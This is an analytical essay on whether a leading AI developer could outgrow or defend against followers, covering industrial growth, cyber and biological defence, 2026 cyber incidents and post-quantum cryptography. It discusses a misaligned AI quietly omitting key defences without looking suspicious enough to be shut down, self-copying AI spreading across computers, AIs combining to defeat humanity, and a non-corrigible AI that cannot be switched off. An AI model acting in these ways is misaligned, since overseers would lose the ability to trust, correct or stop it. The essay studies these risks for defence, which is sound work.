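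The leader could also lose its lead by consuming more of its output than a rival does. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start with equal output, but one reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year while the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much. By the same arithmetic, if the leader reinvested half, a follower that started a year late and reinvested everything would catch up within another year. A government that can force its people to consume less might therefore take the lead in industry despite coming second in AI. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this possibility for authoritarian states.

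A single company would find it much harder to dominate. In the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, even a twelve-month lead would leave it with only $2 trillion, or half a percent of what everyone else had. Davidson later decided that dominance by one company was more plausible than this suggests, because the relevant AI is the much stronger kind that exists at the end of a software intelligence explosion.

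### A small country six months ahead

Kokotajlo expects much faster industrial growth than Binder does. In the online discussion of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. His example was again Israel, this time supposing that it had already built superintelligence and the United States was six months from doing so.

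Israel would earn a huge income from software, drugs, films and consulting, and spend it on minerals and other materials. Its converted factories would already be making good, cheap robots. By the time the United States was converting its first factories, Israel would have advanced ones mass-producing robots and weapons.

Davidson agreed that a country that controlled more than half of the world's useful machinery within six months of the end of the software explosion could outgrow the rest. But he thought it was hard to know whether machinery would double in less than three months that early. Even doubling every three months would be far too slow for Israel, which now produces roughly half a percent of world output. It would need nearly eight doublings in those six months to match everyone else, or one every three to four weeks. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligent systems might design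 tiny self-copying machines and build them in under three months, using thousands of rented laboratories. He put the chance of this above 5% but below 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

### Firms that can wait for the follower

Davidson's other objection was that the leader would need help from companies that already have the machines and the know-how, such as ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. A superintelligent AI working with ASML could probably design a better machine quickly, but it isn't clear who would get the profit. If the leader offered too little, ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower.

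Kokotajlo listed several ways around this. The leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its employees or directors, or pay its suppliers to supply the leader instead. He added that ASML is close to the best possible example, because companies that make robots or raw materials have far more competitors. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its most valuable knowledge on offline computers and in its engineers' heads, and that it built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a very efficient newcomer would need many months to replace them.

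This makes a follower important in a way that comparing models doesn't show. ASML can refuse a bad offer from the leader only if somebody else will soon make a better one. The leader therefore has to share more of its gains when there is a follower, even if the follower never sells ASML anything.

Waiting for a follower costs ASML more as growth speeds up. If investments double in value every year, a payment that arrives a year late is worth half as much. ASML could then refuse any offer from the leader below about half of what a follower twelve months behind would eventually pay. If investments doubled every three months, that minimum would fall to a sixteenth. ASML must also be allowed to sell to the follower, and export controls already stop it from selling its most advanced machines to China. An American follower would therefore give ASML more bargaining power than a Chinese one equally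 far behind.

Governments would have some power over the leader too. Davidson noted that if American companies built robots in Germany, the German government could tax them. Kokotajlo compared this to European colonies, where Europeans built mines, railways and factories, often through trade, but local people did not end up in control. He also doubted that money would buy much once the leader kept its best AI and machines for itself.

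Davidson thought the disagreement came down to four cruxes:

- How far the software intelligence explosion goes.
- How fast industry is growing as that explosion ends, which depends partly on how hard it is to build robots that quickly build more robots.
- How long the leader remains the only one with superintelligence.
- Whether the leader can keep nearly all the gains from trade with companies such as ASML.

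If the follower is twelve months behind, the leader's monopoly on superintelligence lasts only about a year, unless the leader sabotages the follower. Davidson called sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If the leader could hold everyone else back for several years, it would gain a very large industrial lead even if its industry doubled only once a year, and ASML would have no competing developer to wait for.

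## Whether frontier systems can defend against weaker ones

Some harms may require only a fixed level of capability, which followers will eventually reach if the leader lets them continue. But the leader's systems might be able to prevent those harms or limit the damage, a condition known as *defensive dominance*. If it holds, a developer twelve months behind is much less dangerous, although it could still be a rival or a trading partner.

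The argument for defensive dominance starts from the falling training costs that also make followers dangerous. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every developer gets more performance for the same money, so the leader has usually surpassed a given level by the time others reach it.

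Suppose training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, the rate calculated earlier from trends in chips and image recognition, and that nobody changes their budget. A developer that spends 1/*k* of what the leader spends will match the leader's present system after

ln *k* / ln 3.6 years.

If the leader spends $10 billion on a model, a follower that spends $1 billion catches up in 1.8 years, and one that spends $10 million catches up in 5.4 years. A follower that spends a bit more than a quarter of the leader's budget lags by twelve months. The leader therefore meets each danger first and has some time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if extra performance stops being useful, a leader with more chips can run more copies of its model for defence.

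The leader may not encounter every danger first, because some dangerous capabilities may not need a large general-purpose model. DeepMind's AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3, and a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous biological design tool. The leader's own model may also have a dangerous capability without the developer noticing, since developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

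### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defence is more promising than many people in AI safety assume. He objects to the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. By then, the scenario's AI should have cured cancer and is covering the prairies with factories. Buterin asks why only the attacker benefits from such powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

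For disease, Buterin multiplies several modest improvements. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, rapid testing, so that infected people know to stay home, might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways might cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop it. Buterin's overall range is 10- to 20-fold, and the low end wouldn't be enough to stop measles.

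Buterin also expects software security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to use AI to find bugs in their code before they release it. In the short run, an attacker with a much better bug-finder than anyone else would find plenty of flaws. He wants people to be protected from superhumanly persuasive AI by assistants that are loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the persuader.

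All this depends on many local authorities running their own physical security, the attacker being unable to hack them all at once, and people still wanting to defend themselves.

In Buterin's version, the dangerous AI belongs to the leader, and the defenders have the second-best AI. If those defenders can succeed, a leader should find it easier still to defend itself against followers. In the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI would think of something they had missed or would sabotage their preparations. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, since physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. But Kokotajlo accepted the easier claim, that a leader can defend itself against followers. He thought it might be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, provided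 the most powerful ones were not.

Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that people don't usually build defences beforehand. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. The example concerns priorities more than technology, so better AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Why a stronger AI might not be enough

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AI would often fail to stop a badly behaved one. Attack may be easier than defence, since an attacker needs only one opening that the defender has missed. Defenders may also lack resources, because a law-abiding AI can't steal money and computing power as a lawless one can.

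Defence also depends on trust. The people in charge of a well-behaved AI can't be certain that it is well-behaved, so they may not let it do what defence requires. Pilz and colleagues add that some defences need legal permission. An AI that protects a sensitive network might need access to all of it and the authority to act without approval. One that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

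Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That leaves three extreme measures:

- Defenders could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI.
- They could build a friendly AI that is not *corrigible*, meaning that it doesn't let people correct it or switch it off. It wouldn't need anyone's permission to act, but its makers would have to get its goals right before they turned it on.
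- Governments could build an enormous defence system after a first AI catastrophe, provided that enough people survived it.

Byrnes thinks none of them is likely to happen.

A large capability gap solves only part of this problem. If the leader is several years of progress ahead, its AI may find defences that the attacker can't get around and earn enough to pay for them. But the gap doesn't make the AI easier to trust. A fast takeoff would make it harder to trust, because people would have less time to study each new system before they needed its help.

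The leader's AI might also be misaligned and leave gaps in the defences on purpose. Davidson suggested in the discussion with Kokotajlo that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the company would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that experts disagree so much about priorities that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects, omit the ones that mattered, and never look suspicious enough for anyone to shut it down. Davidson's test takes little enough effort to be worth running, but it would catch only an AI that was fairly careless about hiding its sabotage.

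### What defence would need

The leader has to finish its defences before anyone dangerous acquires the capability. Suppose people would need *d* months to design a defence, AI makes the design work *F* times as fast, and installing the defence takes *r* months. The leader is in time if

*d* / *F* + *r* < *W*,

where *W* is the length of the warning. If the design would take people two years and AI works eight times as fast, the design is ready in three months. With a twelve-month warning, that leaves nine months for installation. If installation takes 18 months, the defence comes too late even if AI designs it instantly.

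Defenders' warning period starts when the leader discovers the danger in its own tests, which may be months before it releases a model, so a hidden lead gives them more time to prepare. But the period can end well before a follower catches up if someone steals the leader's model or gets around its safeguards.

The defence also has to reach nearly everywhere that matters. Buterin's 18-fold reduction applies only where people have installed the filters and tests. If a share *c* of the places where a disease spreads have full protection, and people mix evenly, each infected person infects

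*R*₀ × (1 − *c* + *c*/18)

others, where *R*₀ is the number without any protection. For a disease with an *R*₀ of 3, about 71% coverage is enough to stop an outbreak. For one with an *R*₀ of 15, coverage has to reach about 99%.

If a single breach would be catastrophic, even a 99% chance of protecting each system may be too low. With 100 essential systems and an independent 99% chance of protecting each, the chance of protecting all of them is only 37%. The same calculation applies to trying to destroy 100 nuclear launchers and submarines in a first strike.

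Finally, greater skill has to be able to block the harm. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI that is very good at predicting proteins but still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They also point out that the leader's advantage is largest against individuals. States and large companies can build systems much closer to the leader's, so they are harder to defend against than a criminal with an old model.

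### Cyberattack, disease and runaway copies

Cyberattacks fit these conditions best. Better AI finds more flaws, and software developers can search their own source code before anyone else sees it. A finished repair is very easy to copy, but someone still has to install it. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that using AI to find flaws helps only organisations with the processes and staff to deal with the results. When defence fails, the victim can usually restore its systems, although an attack on a hospital or power grid could kill people first.

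Engineered disease is much harder to defend against. Vaccines or air filters have to reach billions of people, and one successful release could start a pandemic. Controlling what an attacker needs may be more practical. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA, which need only a limited number of suppliers to cooperate. These measures wouldn't stop an attacker who already had the equipment.

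Defenders also can't count on a long lag in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the risky tasks the testers set. Completing test questions is not the same as being able to make a weapon, but a model that never refuses does nothing itself to prevent misuse.

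An AI that copies itself from computer to computer would be dangerous partly because there could be so many copies. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could beat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. The leader should have the advantage in numbers because it normally has more chips. A few cloud companies also own much of the world's AI computing, and Pilz and colleagues propose that these companies check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm.

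Whether defenders can contain the copies depends on how fast they find and remove them. If the number of copies would double every week without interference, defenders have to remove each one within about ten days on average for the total to fall. (The growth rate is ln 2 per week, so the average lifetime has to be shorter than 1/ln 2 weeks.) Copies that spread slowly and stay quiet would be harder to find, and a few missed copies could multiply again. Defenders would also need permission to search other people's computers, including those in hostile countries, while the AI would spread without permission.

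### Finding flaws and repairing them in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software early. This was close to a deliberate test of defensive dominance. AISI describes the lag in cyber capability between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If that lag is six to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or November, but AISI warned against assuming that open models would repeat such a large jump on schedule.

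Defenders found and fixed many flaws that year. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, on the scale of this work. Major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Nobody has separated Mythos Preview's contribution from that of other models, so these numbers show that AI speeds up repair but don't measure how much the restricted release helped.

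Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the attackers combined readily available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Much of the software came from people who test their own organisations' security. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

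Attackers were finding familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, and the NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An NCSC forecast had predicted something similar, with AI increasing attacks by 2027 on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes. The victims needed to use existing defences, and a more capable defensive AI would not have made much difference to an organisation that ignored the old advice.

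The phrase "nearly everything it had seen" may slightly overstate the defenders' success. The NCSC describes current tools as noisy and easy to detect, and warns that future ones may be stealthier. If some attacks already are, they would be missing from the agency's sample.

Resold access also weakens the idea of a warning period. Someone who buys stolen access to a leader's model has no lag in whatever its safeguards still allow. Open models lack those safeguards and can be very cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, but V4 Pro got less far in the network, so all 70 might fail at the same step. Against thousands of poorly protected targets, though, V4 Pro's low price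 would matter more than its weaker skills.

Repairs can even help attackers. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes that users had not yet received. Developers therefore need to deliver every repair quickly, even if AI finds a thousand flaws.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the explanation the NCSC's David Chismon gave in September for why defenders mostly can't yet let AI install the repairs. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, and it can keep trying. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, and it has to act on systems that people are using. A bad repair could shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack, so a person has to approve repairs and take responsibility for them. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

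Caution about AI is already slowing defence, which supports one of Byrnes's points. Byrnes worried about whether people could trust an AI's goals, while Chismon is mostly concerned about ordinary mistakes and who answers for them. Engineers can reduce that problem by testing changes and making them easy to undo. The British government is trying to do this through Cyber Shield, a project that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services.

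The pressure to act quickly has grown since then. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by then two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC told organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Few large organisations can install fixes that quickly if a person has to approve every change.

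These attacks are a limited guide to transformative AI. The attackers were people using old methods, and their victims could mostly recover. A follower's system that invented new kinds of attack, or needed to succeed only once, would be much harder to defend against. The delays in installing fixes are more likely to persist, because they are caused by the defenders' organisations rather than the attackers' models.

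### The cryptography findings

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more serious kind of flaw. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so programmers can't fix them by correcting a few lines of code. The companies told the American government first. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not reveal which methods were weak or how they had found out.

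The leaders had encountered a danger before it was public and had used the time to prepare, as Pilz and colleagues had hoped. They also had a replacement available in *post-quantum cryptography*, a set of newer methods that mathematicians developed in case quantum computers broke the old ones. The American standards for it use different mathematics, and the new weaknesses don't affect them.

Post-quantum cryptography still has to be installed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their most critical systems. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, urges everyone else to hurry too. Those eight companies run a large part of the internet, but banks, governments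 and makers of household devices have to update their own systems.

If a follower needed twelve months to find the same weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have switched by then. A follower six months behind could find them around the time the two companies finished switching, and slower organisations would still be exposed. Since two developers made the discoveries separately within a few months, others that reach the same level will probably make them too. Competitors also know from the announcement that there is something to find, and, in the words of the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

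OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to lengthen the warning time. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) describes new safeguards on their public and internal models, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports restrictions on access to cryptographic research. These measures affect only people who use the two companies' models. If the weaknesses affect message encryption, a spy who recorded messages years ago could also read them once the method became known, even if the senders had since switched to new encryption.

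This is close to the best case for defence. AI found the problem, but people had spent years designing the replacement because they feared a different threat. Leaders with transformative AI may discover dangers nobody has prepared for, and would then have to invent a defence before they could start installing it.

### Keeping followers from building dangerous systems

Where defence would come too late, the alternative is to stop followers from building the dangerous system. Kokotajlo compares this to catching murderers, which societies do because they couldn't feasibly give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. Buterin would rather strengthen everyone's defences, or "armor the sheep", than hunt down every attacker. Hunting down attackers requires somebody powerful enough to watch everyone, and a misaligned AI could take over the whole surveillance system.

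Followers need large numbers of advanced chips, so governments could limit who gets the chips or monitor how they use them. Governments could also discourage developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. But any fixed limit on computing would lose its effect as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves every nine months, as it did in image recognition, then after five years a developer needs only about a hundredth as much. A computing threshold low enough to cover every dangerous training run in 2027 would have to be about a hundredth as high by 2032. It would then apply to many more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a pause to work best while only a few developers have the capability.

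It may already be too late to keep powerful hacking AI from malicious users. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine such AI to well-meaning users. Nobody can withdraw open models that people have already downloaded, but this doesn't show that it is too late to restrict future models.

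A leader could instead stop its followers by force. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that this would be risky or bloody in a fairly slow takeoff, because followers would still be strong enough to resist. If the leader does nothing, many people will own AGI that obeys them, and the first to attack will probably win. The essay compares their position to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer peace. This looks too pessimistic for nuclear-armed states, because the victim of a first attack may be able to retaliate. The danger is greater from small groups that could attack anonymously.

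Preventing followers from building also makes everyone more dependent on the leader. If the leader's AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody would have a comparable system to resist it with. Buterin therefore wants technology to spread enough to keep a balance of power, even though he wants superintelligence to arrive more slowly. Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI isn't the only way forward. He prefers international regulation of AGI development, which he thinks could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

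Noah Weinberger, a politics student who joined their discussion, doubted that a binding global treaty was possible while five countries could veto UN Security Council decisions. The United States and China could make a treaty without the Council, so the veto is less of an obstacle than it sounds. They would have more trouble checking each other's compliance. Buterin also expects armed forces to demand exemptions, which would leave some of the most dangerous projects outside the treaty.

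Prevention could be useful even if it only delayed followers. If a follower were 12 months behind, delaying it by another 12 would give defenders time to install defences that take 18 months to put in place. If the follower is in another nuclear-armed country, the leader would probably have to negotiate to get the extra year. In return, the follower could ask for limits on the leader's own development or early access to the defences.
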